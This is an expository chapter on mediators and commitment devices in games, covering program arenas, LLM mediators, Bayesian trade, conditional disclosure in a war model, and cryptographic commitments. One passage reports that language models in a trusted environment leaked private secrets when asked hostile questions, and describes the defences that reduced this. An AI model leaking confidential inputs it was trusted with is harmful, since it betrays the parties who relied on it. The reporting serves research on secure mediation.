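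Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the idea in the 1980s to communication equilibrium, in which players first report privately to the mediator, which bases its recommendations on their reports. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) describes a version with new reports and advice at every stage of a longer game. Reports help when players know different things, but they don't help here, because a player who obeys a recommendation to cooperate gets 1 less than by disobeying it, whatever anyone has reported.

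*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists such recommendations, along with non-binding talk, among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma. A player who only receives advice can still defect after learning what the mediator recommends, but delegating to the mediator removes that option.

### Programs in a sealed arena

A mediator can receive programs as its messages. Imagine a sealed computer, an arena, that works as follows:

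1. Each player writes a negotiator, a program separate from the player itself, and submits it.
2. Inside the arena, the negotiators read each other, run each other or search for proofs about each other, as in an ordinary program game.
3. They settle on an outcome.
4. The arena reports the verdict, such as "deal" or "no deal", and gives neither player the other's code.

This is a verdict-only design. The negotiators can still do all the reasoning that lets FairBot cooperate with a stranger, but only they see the evidence. The players can stay as opaque as they like, so even people, who have no source code to show, could take part. Each player has reason to submit a negotiator that is easy to analyse, since one that the other side can't understand will tend to end in "no deal". The negotiator needs to contain only what the deal requires, so a program written to agree on mutual cooperation can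 leave out its owner's threshold for giving in to threats.

The arena doesn't make anyone follow the verdict. After "deal", a player who expects the other to cooperate can still get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. If nobody enforces the verdict, it is only a recommendation, and the argument against recommendations applies in full. A player who means to defect could submit an honest negotiator that contains no trace of the plan, so no amount of inspection by the other negotiator would reveal it.

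Defenders of the arena have a fair reply, which is that open source code has exactly the same gap. A player can publish one program and then act on another. Hiding the programs adds nothing to that problem, and any device that makes players act on published programs could make them act on verdicts too. So the objection doesn't show that secrecy prevents cooperation. It shows that the arena solves the problem of exposure and leaves enforcement to something else. (Some defenders go further and expect sufficiently intelligent parties to predict whether a verdict will hold. That may be so, but an accurate prediction could also be that it won't.)

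The simplest fix is to have the arena carry out the result it computes. It then meets Monderer and Tennenholtz's definition of a mediator, because programs up to a fixed length form a finite set of messages. But they also proved that a minimal mediator, which receives only each player's choice to delegate, can implement any mediated equilibrium. So if everyone knows the payoffs and the plan, submitting a program achieves no more than telling the mediator "act for me".

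Programs are useful when the players can't write the plan in advance because they don't know each other's limits. Suppose a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 60. A mediator that knows neither number can't tell which prices would suit both, but each player can include its limit in the program it submits, and the programs can negotiate a price when the mediator runs them.

Even a short verdict reveals some information. If the verdict is "deal" at a price of 55, the seller learns that the buyer's limit is at least 55. If the arena lets a player return with new negotiators any number of times, the player will learn the other side's threshold almost as surely as it would from a copy of the other side's program. The time the negotiators take can also leak information, unless the arena always waits the same interval before reporting.

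### The spur safe

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of emulated human minds, which can copy themselves. A spur is a copy made for one short task. A spur safe is a sealed computer where spurs from two parties can examine each other and discuss a contract for several hours. Each spur then sends its owner one report from a short list, such as "enter the contract", "do not enter" or "maybe". The safe deletes everything else, including the spurs.

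The arena produces one verdict for everybody, whereas the spur safe sends each owner a separate report. With the spur safe, the parties don't have to agree on what counts as trustworthy, because each copy has its owner's mind and applies its owner's standards. However, each party puts everything it knows into the safe, while a negotiator would have carried only part of that knowledge.

Choosing one of three values conveys at most about 1.6 bits, but this limit doesn't control what the report is about. A copy that has studied the other side could follow a secret arrangement with its owner and report "enter" if the other side's threshold is below 50 and "do not enter" otherwise. The safe would pass on the report, and nobody else could tell that it concerned the threshold rather than the contract. Both sides could prevent this by approving a single program that computes the verdict for both,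 but they would then have to agree on the standard after all.

### A language model as go-between

It is hard to write down a standard for many questions people would want to ask a mediator. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the question in ordinary language and letting a language model answer it. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the list of permitted outputs. The paper's simplest example is an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a whole number, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

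Cryptography already solves that puzzle more efficiently. The proposal is for questions that no one knows how to turn into a formula. Research groups could submit descriptions of their current projects and learn only whether any of them compete. A regulator could ask whether a company stores passwords unsafely and receive only a "YES" or "NO", without seeing any of the company's code.

This requires a model that keeps no memory of what it has read, releases information only by the agreed route, and is good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues consider each of these only partly achievable at present. They illustrate the ideal with a model built into a chip, which the parties X-ray to compare with its blueprint, place in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off to erase its memory. They accept that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on proofs. Nobody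 can prove that a model computes the right function when the parties have stated it in English.

Their one experiment tested whether a model could check a solution competently. They generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether a colouring with three colours was valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time overall. Its "YES" answers were right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. A mediator with the same error rates would turn away 86 of every 100 cooperative programs, and 17 of every 100 programs it approved would defect.

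These figures are weak evidence about current models. The prompt may also have made the task harder, because its instructions numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but its example numbered them from 0 to 2. The model did better when it wrote code to check the colouring, so a mediator could use ordinary software for such checks and the model only for questions that need judgement.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working system of this kind. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a trusted execution environment and had them answer questions about a private document, find what several private lists have in common, and search a private database. The hardware keeps the machine's owner from reading the data, but it does not stop the model from repeating a secret in its answer. When asked hostile questions about the document,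 two of the three models revealed secrets every time, and the third did so in 57% of cases.

Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model, Qwen3-8B, to check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. With both safeguards, leakage fell to 5% or less on average in all three tasks. The check added 8.6 seconds to an answer that otherwise took 2 or 3, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds. They also padded every answer to the same length, because the time a model takes to reply can reveal, for example, how much two lists overlap.

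There are two reasons to treat the 5% with caution. The judge that decided whether a paraphrased answer still revealed a secret was also Qwen3-8B, so it could easily have missed the same hints as the checking model. The system also had a list of the secret words in advance, and no such list would exist for a negotiator's weaknesses. However, these models answered in free text, which leaves far more room for leaks than a choice between "deal" and "no deal".

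### Making the verdict carry itself out

A mediator can sometimes hold the things that the players are bargaining over. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of an idea. An inventor has to reveal an invention before a buyer will pay for it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) described this paradox.

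In the proposed solution, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, where the buyer's agent can inspect the invention in full. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), later work on the same design, explains that if the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment in a single transaction. If they don't agree, the buyer receives nothing. This is a form of conditional disclosure, since the inventor's secret reaches only a buyer who has committed to pay.

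Neither party can go back on the deal, because the exchange happens inside the mediator. Bill and Rose could swap their caps the same way by first handing both to a friend. This method works for anything a mediator can hold and release, such as money, data or caps, but not when cooperating means refraining from an attack for the next ten years.

Stephenson and colleagues include two mistakes by AI agents in their model, overpayment and unwise disclosure. They find that spending caps and minimum prices preserve most of the gains. An agent with a spending cap of 100 can cost its owner at most 100, however badly it misjudges the invention. They also find that if an invention is worth more than the hardware can fully protect, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing none.

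The designs compare as follows:

| Mediator | What it sees | What it does | What the players learn | What each party must trust it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One that recommends** | Nothing, or the players' private reports | Advises each player | Their own recommendation | Drawing from the agreed distribution and keeping each player's advice private |
| **One that acts** | Who has delegated | Moves for those who delegate | The resulting actions | Following its announced plan |
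| **Arena** | Both negotiators in full | Runs them | The verdict | Running the submitted programs correctly and leaking nothing else |
| **Spur safe** | Complete copies of both parties | Lets the copies examine each other | One short report from their own copy | Passing on only that report and deleting the rest |
| **Language model** | The private inputs | Answers the agreed question | One of the permitted answers | Judging correctly, remembering nothing and leaking nothing |
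| **NDAI agreement** | The invention and the buyer's budget | Lets agents bargain, then makes the exchange | The invention and the payment, or that there is no deal | Keeping the invention secret and releasing both sides together |

A mediator that receives more information can answer harder questions, but it can also do more damage if it is dishonest or if someone breaks into it. The mediator that acts for the players needs no secrets, though a dishonest one could still cooperate on behalf of one player and defect on behalf of the other. Later sections cover dishonest mediators, hardware that makes cheating harder, and protocols that replace the mediator.

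### How language models use a mediator

Delegating is weakly dominant in theory, but players have to recognise that it is. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models recognise this, and compared mediation with three other ways of sustaining cooperation. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

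The models played four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. In a public goods game, three players could pay into a pool that grew by half before all three shared it equally. The traveller's dilemma had two sellers who could each gain by undercutting the other, and the trust game had an investor and a partner who could keep the returns. The models played each game as it stands and with each of these additions:

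- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners and see the new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Each model proposes a mediator, they vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposes payments between players that depend on their actions, and the models vote on the proposals and then accept or reject the winner.

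A contract changes the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the models played, a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 makes cooperation dominant. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these additions except the simpler form of reputation can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. (Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the simpler form of reputation has a slightly weaker guarantee.) The models' results were much less uniform. In the first two columns of figures, 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate:

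| | All six models equally common | After selection | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing added** | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| **Reputation** | 0.321 | not applicable | 1.41 |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 0.227 | not applicable | 1.36 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

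For the "after selection" column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no mechanism added, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated with any regularity. With mediation, it removed the models that failed to delegate.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperative move lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so an average payoff of 1.83 means that about 83% of moves were cooperative. With nothing added to the game, about 10% were. Contracts and mediation did about equally well in this game, and their overall results (0.801 ± 0.037 and 0.695 ± 0.082) are too close to show which is better.

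Most of the failures under mediation came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often declined to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Bad proposals also caused failures. Delegation by everyone was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and the share was about 22 points lower in the other two games. But one good proposal was often enough, because the models could vote for it.

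In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mediation and contracts did well because they are easy to understand. With mediation, a player only has to decide whether to delegate, while a player who relies on reputation has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. That would also explain why fuller records made things worse. He adds that the experiments tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might do better if the players first agreed on how to read the records.

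The experiment's conditions favoured mediation. The software always carried out the winning plan, so the models didn't have to judge whether to trust it. The payoffs were in the prompt, so no model had private limits to protect. The models also submitted no programs. Tewolde and colleagues list games with open source code among the mechanisms they would like to add, so nobody has yet compared a mediator with program equilibrium on the same models and games.

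## What if the players also hold private information?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each of them, so they only need a way to commit to it. A buyer and a seller who don't know each other's price limits must also find out whether any deal is worth committing to. Each has a reason to misstate its limit, even when the contract is binding.

### Bayesian games

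Game theorists model private information with a Bayesian game, in which each player knows its own type and the probability of each combination of the others' types. A strategy names an action for every type the player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own action.

Let $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$ be the players' types, drawn from a distribution $q$ that everyone knows, and let $\mu(\cdot\,|\,t)$ be a plan that assigns joint actions, possibly random, to each combination of types. A player $i$ of type $t_i$ then expects

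$$x_i(t_i)=\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim q(\cdot|t_i)}\;u_i\big(t,\mu(\cdot\,|\,t)\big),$$

where $t_{-i}$ stands for the other players' types. Payoffs that some plan produces are called feasible.

Suppose a seller's cost is either 0 or 80, a buyer values the good at either 20 or 100, and all four combinations are equally likely. A natural plan is to trade at the midpoint between cost and value whenever the value exceeds the cost, which rules out only a cost of 80 with a value of 20. An honest buyer with a value of 100 pays the low-cost seller 50 or the high-cost seller 90, for an average gain of 30. If it claims a value of 20 instead, it buys only from the low-cost seller, at a price of 10. It then gains 90 half the time, or 45 on average, so it does better by lying.

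A plan is incentive compatible if no type gains by posing as another. For every true type $t_i$ and every false report $s_i$,

$$x_i(t_i)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim q(\cdot|t_i)}\;u_i\big(t,\mu(\cdot\,|\,s_i,t_{-i})\big).$$

A plan is interim individually rational if every type gets at least what it could secure while the others did their worst to it. "Interim" means that the player knows its own type and not yet the others'. Formally, the other players must have a punishment $\tau_{-j}$ such that, for every type $t_j$ of player $j$,

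$$x_j(t_j)\ \ge\ \max_{a_j}\ \mathbb{E}_{t_{-j}\sim q(\cdot|t_j)}\;u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j}(\cdot\,|\,t_{-j}))\big).$$

This is the minimax payoff from the folk theorem for programs, adapted to private information. In the trade, either party can walk away, so the minimum is 0 for every type. The halfway price gives every type at least 5 on average, so it meets this condition and fails only the honesty condition.

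### Why binding contracts do not fix the trade

No other pricing rule solves the problem either. Take any rule that makes every worthwhile trade happen, and look first at the buyer:

1. A buyer with a value of 20 gets the good half the time, so it will pay at most 10 on average.
2. A buyer with a value of 100 always gets the good. If it posed as the other type, it would get the good half as often, which costs it 50. An honest buyer will therefore pay at most 50 more than the other type, or 60.
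3. Both types are equally likely, so the buyer pays at most 35 on average.

A seller with a cost of 80 sells half the time, so it needs at least 40 on average to cover its cost. A seller with no cost could pose as that seller and collect the same amount, so it must also get at least 40. The buyer will pay at most 35, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 5.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general theorem in 1983. It applies when the seller's cost and the buyer's value vary independently and continuously over overlapping ranges. No rule can then make every worthwhile trade happen while keeping both parties honest, leaving no type of buyer or seller worse off than without a trade, and requiring no outside money. This is true even if the parties can bind themselves to any rule they like.

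### What the devices can disclose

Whether conditional commitments can recover those trades depends on what they reveal about types. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, studied players who submit commitment devices, which are abstract versions of programs. Each device selects its owner's action after examining the other devices, but it cannot prove anything about its owner's type. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational, so these devices do not recover the missing 5.

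In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012), players write contracts in a formal language, and each contract can respond to the full text of the others. The paper's everyday example is a Pennsylvania tax rule that exempts commuters from any state with a reciprocal agreement. These contracts give a folk theorem if everyone knows the payoffs, but with private information they support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could.

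In an earlier version of the paper, Peters and Szentes (2009) explain that one difficulty is that a contract can reveal the player's type, because different types may offer different contracts. A player who plans to deviate can use that information. Players can reveal less by having several types offer the same contract and leaving part of their choice of action until later. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe this as unconditional disclosure and conclude that it sustains fewer payoffs than Forges's devices do.

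DiGiovanni and Clifton's own devices can prove their owner's type and choose whom to prove it to, depending on the other players' devices. Incentive compatibility then drops out:

| Work | Disclosure of types | Payoffs possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Peters and Szentes** | Unconditional, through the contract | A smaller set than Forges's |
| **Forges** | None | Feasible, incentive compatible, interim individually rational |
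| **DiGiovanni and Clifton** | Conditional on the other devices | Feasible, interim individually rational |

Only the last of these allows the halfway price in the example above.

### Why not simply disclose?

If players can prove their types, they may not need conditions. Game theorists have known since 1981 that voluntary disclosure can unravel secrecy. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) summarise the argument in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. The player with the best possible type proves it to avoid being mistaken for a worse type. The next best type then has the same reason to disclose, since it is now the best of those still silent. This continues until only the worst type has reason to stay silent, so silence reveals that type too.

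The argument works only if the other side responds to every small improvement in what it believes. Suppose product quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a buyer will buy only if it expects quality of at least 3/4. Every seller with quality above 1/2 can prove that its quality exceeds 1/2 and reveal nothing more. The average quality of these sellers is 3/4, so they all make a sale, and even the best of them gains nothing by proving more.

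Unraveling can also stop when the other side can use the disclosed information to its own advantage. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who proves to a monopolist how much it values a good. The monopolist then charges exactly that amount, so the buyer gains nothing from the trade. In games of this kind, Ali and colleagues find equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none.

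DiGiovanni and Clifton add a third obstacle, which is that the proof may also expose something harmful.

### Two countries near war

Their example adapts a 2011 model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. These numbers satisfy the paper's conditions:

- The territory is worth 100, and a war costs each side 10.
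- Country 2 is strong with probability 1/4 and would then win a war 70% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 30% of the time.
- Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. A sneak attack on the right place gains country 1 5 and costs country 2 15. An attack on the wrong place costs country 1 10.

A strong country 2 expects 60 from war and a weak one 20. If country 1 offers 60, both types accept and it keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak country accepts and leaves it 80, while a strong one fights and leaves it 20, for an average of 65. So country 1 offers 20, and there is a war one time in four. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, show that this happens whenever the probability of a strong country is below

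$$\frac{p_S-p_W}{p_S-p_W+c_1+c_2}=\frac{0.7-0.3}{0.7-0.3+0.1+0.1}=\frac23,$$

where $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the two chances of winning and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of war as fractions of the territory's value. Country 1 makes no sneak attack, because a guess would lose it 2.5 on average.

A strong country 2 could let in inspectors, but they would also see its weak point. Country 1 would then offer 60, just enough to avoid war, and attack anyway. Country 2 would get 45 instead of the 60 it expects from fighting, and a weak country 2 would get 5 instead of 20. So neither type lets inspectors in, and the war still happens one time in four.

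Forges's devices can't guarantee peace here either. Without proof, a weak country can always claim to be strong, so a deal that always keeps the peace must give both types the same share. Country 1 can secure 50 on average by fighting, so it will give up at most 50. A strong country 2 can secure at least 52.5 (its war payoff of 60 minus the average damage from a sneak attack on a random location), so no share satisfies both countries.

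### The theorem on conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a set of agreed devices $d=(d_1,\dots,d_n)$. Each device takes its owner's type as a hidden input, so all types of a player can submit the same device without revealing the player's type.

1. Each device checks whether the other players submitted the agreed devices.
2. It discloses its owner's type to every player who did, and to nobody else.
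3. If everyone did, the players now know one another's types, and each plays its part of the agreed plan $\mu(\cdot\,|\,t)$.
4. If player $j$ alone submitted something else, the others still disclose to one another but not to $j$, and they carry out the punishment $\tau_{-j}$.

Let the agreed plan give a strong country 2 a share of 70 and a weak one 22, with no sneak attack. The results are:

| | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
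|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 60, by war | 20 | 65 |
| **Unconditional disclosure** | 45 | 5 | 75 |
| **Conditional disclosure** | 70 | 22 | 66 |

To show that this is an equilibrium, suppose player $j$ submits a different device, which ends up taking some action $a'_j$. The others punish it, and interim individual rationality implies

$$\mathbb{E}\,u_j\big(t,(a'_j,\tau_{-j}(\cdot\,|\,t_{-j}))\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,u_j\big(t,\mu(\cdot\,|\,t)\big),$$

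with both averages taken over the types that $j$ doesn't know. So $j$ doesn't gain. If country 1 deviates, country 2 refuses every offer, and country 1 gets 50 from war instead of 66. If country 2 deviates, country 1 offers nothing and attacks a random location, which leaves a strong country 52.5 and a weak one 12.5.

The deviator must not learn the others' types, because the punishment may work only if it doesn't know them. If country 2 disclosed its weak point to a deviating country 1, the punishment would leave country 1 with 55, since it would add the gain from a successful attack to the 50 it gets from war. Country 1 would still prefer the agreed plan, but it would deviate from a plan that gave it between 50 and 55. The punishers don't need to know the deviator's type, because the definition requires a single punishment that works against all of its types.

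The plan doesn't need to satisfy incentive compatibility because it uses proven types instead of reported ones. A weak country 2 would prefer the strong country's 70, but its device can disclose only its true type or nothing, and disclosing nothing brings punishment.

Conversely, a plan isn't an equilibrium if some player expects less than the minimum from it, because that player can instead submit a device that plays its best response to whatever the others do. The efficient payoffs that are attainable are therefore those that meet the minimum, though DiGiovanni and Clifton describe every efficient payoff as attainable. For example, a peaceful outcome in which country 1 takes the whole territory is efficient, but country 2 would rather fight. At least one efficient payoff always meets the minimum, because the players can start from any equilibrium of the base game and improve on it for each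 combination of types.

The minimum can be well below what the players would get without any devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the deal gives a strong country 70 and a weak one 30. With the numbers used here, country 1 would average 60, less than the 65 it gets when nobody discloses anything. The deal is still an equilibrium because country 1 would get only 50 if punished. As with the folk theorem for complete information, the players still have to agree on which deal to enforce.

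### A program that discloses conditionally

Like CliqueBot, the devices in the theorem avoid circular reasoning by checking identity, so they also fail with any unfamiliar device that would behave the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote ϵGroundedFairSIRBot ("SIR" stands for "strategic information revelation"), a program that checks behaviour by simulation. It extends ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent.

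Other programs can call a player's program in two modes. In action mode, it runs the other programs to see whether they disclose their private information and play their part of the plan. If they do both, it plays its own part, and otherwise it punishes. In disclosure mode, it discloses to another player if that player discloses to it and is either following the plan or joining in a punishment. With a small probability it discloses without checking, which keeps the programs from calling each other forever.

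Private information makes it harder to stop the chain of simulations than it was for FairBot. A program can't play its part of the plan without checking, because its part may depend on what the others disclose. For example, country 1 doesn't know whether to offer 70 or 22 until it knows country 2's strength. So when the next simulation is due to stop, the program checks only whether the others disclose, and cuts off any program that tries to start a further simulation. As a result, it occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

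All the programs also read the same random numbers, one for each depth of simulation, so they stop together. The programs don't receive the depth as input, so none of them can behave well only in simulations.

The simulations are certain to end once two successive random numbers fall below ε. At ε = 0.05, that takes roughly 400 levels on average. With two players, each call can start two more, so running every call separately would be impossible. But the calls at each level repeat one another, so a computer that stored the results would need to run only four calls per level.

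This gives an approximate equilibrium. If $\bar u$ is the highest payoff any player can get in the base game, a deviator can gain at most

$$\delta=\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right).$$

At ε = 0.05 that is about 11% of $\bar u$, and at ε = 0.01 about 2%, though the smaller ε raises the average depth to roughly 10,000 levels. The gain is possible because the program sometimes discloses to a player, or cooperates with it, without a full check.

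If a player's type were written in its open source program, the other players could read it before any condition on disclosing it applied. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest keeping the type in a separate module that the other players can't read. They also suggest putting copies of the players in a sealed box, much like the spur safe, that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another player's device has refused to disclose.

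### What the theorem takes for granted

Disclosure has to be verifiable. If a weak country could fake an inspection, it would collect 70, and the set of possible payoffs would shrink back to Forges's. Verifiability is a more realistic assumption for some secrets than for others. Inspectors can count tanks, but they have no obvious way to check the most a buyer would pay. A limit written into a program is easier to check, if the program actually makes the decision.

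The devices also have to carry out punishments that hurt the punisher. A weak country 2 facing a deviator must refuse even an offer of 90 and fight a war from which it expects 20. A random sneak attack lowers country 1's payoff by 2.5 on average. People and governments often back down from threats like these, and a player who expects that has less reason to follow the plan.

The commitment also has to come before the disclosure. If country 1 could withdraw after the inspection, country 2 would again be disclosing unconditionally. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) studied a setting closer to ordinary negotiation, where the players talk without a mediator and can still reject a contract after exchanging information.

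Conditional disclosure protects a secret only from players who refuse the deal, so even when everything works, the players who accept it learn one another's types. Country 1 then knows where the weak point is, and its promise not to attack has to hold for as long as the weak point exists. Compared with no disclosure, a strong country gains 10 from the deal and a weak one gains 2, but either would lose 15 from a later attack. A strong country would therefore be better off on average without the deal if the chance of a later attack were above about 67%, and a weak country if it were above about 13%.

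DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough to meet it.

### Disclosing only the part that matters

If inspectors could certify country 2's strength without seeing its weak point, a strong country could prove its strength safely, country 1 would offer it 60, and there would be no war. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that conditional disclosure would be unnecessary in this case. Commitments would need to be incentive compatible only for the information that is still hidden, and country 2 has no reason to lie about where its weak point is when the deal doesn't depend on it.

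But the strong country gets 60 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it is indifferent to disclosing, like Ali and colleagues' buyer facing a monopolist. DiGiovanni and Clifton incorrectly write that it prefers to disclose. All the savings from peace go to country 1, whose average rises from 65 to 70. Because the strong country is indifferent, silence followed by war is also an equilibrium. If country 1 committed in advance to offer 61 for proof of strength, the strong country would have a reason to disclose.

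In other games, partial disclosure isn't enough to reach the best total. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from a 2015 article by Kovenock, Morath and Münster, in which two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, whether or not they win. Each firm's value $s$ is private and uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, each bids $s^2/2$, and their combined expected gain is 1/3. If they agreed to bid nothing and let a coin toss decide, their combined expected gain would be 1/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing, for a combined expected gain of almost 2/3. That plan isn't incentive compatible, since a firm with a low value would gain by claiming a high one.

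Partial and conditional disclosure can also be combined. In the war example, country 2 could prove only its strength, once country 1 had committed to the agreed shares of 70 and 22. Country 1 would never learn where the weak point was, so it would still lose 2.5 on average if it launched a sneak attack. Country 2 would no longer depend on a promise that had to hold indefinitely.

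## Can a player prove what its program will do without showing it?

Country 2 could have avoided war safely if it had been able to certify its strength without revealing its weak point. A program is easier to certify this way than a country, because its text can be written as a long number, and cryptographers know how to prove statements about a number that stays secret. The player first seals its program, so that the player cannot swap in a different one later, and then proves a statement about the sealed text.

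### Sealing a program

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) starts with a game in which player 1 secretly picks one of two options and seals the choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks one. Player 1 wins by opening the envelope and showing that the choices differ, and loses if they match or if it destroys the envelope. Player 1 can replace the envelope with a cryptographic commitment, which is hiding (player 2 cannot read the choice) and binding (player 1 cannot change it).

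Neither property forces the sender to open the commitment. In the envelope game, refusing to open the envelope counts as a loss, and any agreement that relies on commitments needs a similar rule.

A simple way to commit to a program without showing it is to publish its hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the program's text. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same hash, so the owner has no known feasible way to swap in a different program later. But the hash does not hide a program that others can guess. Suppose a threatener knows everything in the program from the first section except its threshold, which is a whole number from 0 to 200. The threatener can hash all 201 versions and see which one matches the published hash.

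The remedy is to add a random string to the program before hashing it and to reveal the string only when opening the commitment. With 128 random bits, the threatener would have to try about $3.4\times10^{38}$ strings for each version. At a trillion tries per second, this would take about $10^{19}$ years.

A computer with unlimited power could still break these commitments. This is a problem for game theory, which normally assumes that players work out everything that follows from what they have seen. Such players could read the contents of a commitment as soon as they received it. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a version of Nash equilibrium that considers only deviations a computer could carry out in a reasonable time and ignores negligible gains. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the game with sealed envelopes has a counterpart in the game with commitments.

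### A commitment in small numbers

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses a different commitment that makes proofs easier. It relies on arithmetic modulo a prime number $q$, which means dividing every result by $q$ and keeping the remainder. Real systems use enormous primes, but $q=23$ is enough to show the method. The powers of $g=2$ and the powers of $h=3$ run through the same 11 numbers, in a different order, before they repeat.

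To seal a single bit, the sender picks a secret random exponent $\rho$ from 1 to 10 and publishes

$$C=\begin{cases}g^{\rho} & \text{if the bit is 0,}\\ h^{\rho} & \text{if the bit is 1.}\end{cases}$$

If the bit is 1 and $\rho=5$, then $3^5=243$, which leaves a remainder of 13, so $C=13$. But $2^7=128$ also leaves a remainder of 13, so $C=13$ could also be a commitment to 0 with $\rho=7$. The receiver cannot tell which bit the sender committed to, however powerful its computer is.

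Here it is the binding that depends on limited computing power. A sender who knew both exponents, 5 and 7, could open the commitment either way. With a prime this small, anyone can find the other exponent by trying all ten. This task is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible method for large primes. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on its difficulty. A large quantum computer could probably solve it, and the scheme would then need a different hard problem. The sender must also have no influence over the choice of $g$ and $h$, since it could otherwise pick a pair whose relationship it already knows.

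### Proving without opening

Suppose the sender wants to prove that 13 is a commitment to 1 without revealing its exponent. It has to show that it knows a $\rho$ for which $3^\rho=13$. Claus Schnorr published a protocol for this in 1991:

1. The prover picks a random number $r$, here 7, and sends $\alpha=3^7=2$.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge $\beta$ from 1 to 11, here 4.
3. The prover sends $\gamma=r+\beta\rho=7+4\cdot5=27$, which is 5 modulo 11. (Exponents repeat after 11 steps, so the prover reduces them modulo 11.)
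4. The verifier checks that $3^\gamma=\alpha\,C^\beta$. The left side is $3^5=13$. The right side is $2\cdot13^4=2\cdot18=36$, which is also 13.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and this protocol has all of them.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover always passes. That follows from the algebra, because $3^{r+\beta\rho}=3^r\cdot(3^\rho)^\beta$.

*Soundness* means that a prover who lacks the secret almost always fails. Suppose that after sending $\alpha=2$ a prover could answer both the challenge 4 (with 5) and the challenge 9 (with 8). It could then calculate

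$$\rho=\frac{5-8}{4-9}=\frac{3}{5}=5 \pmod{11},$$

so it would know the exponent after all. A prover who doesn't know the exponent can therefore prepare for at most one of the 11 challenges. With a large prime, its chance of getting that one is negligible.

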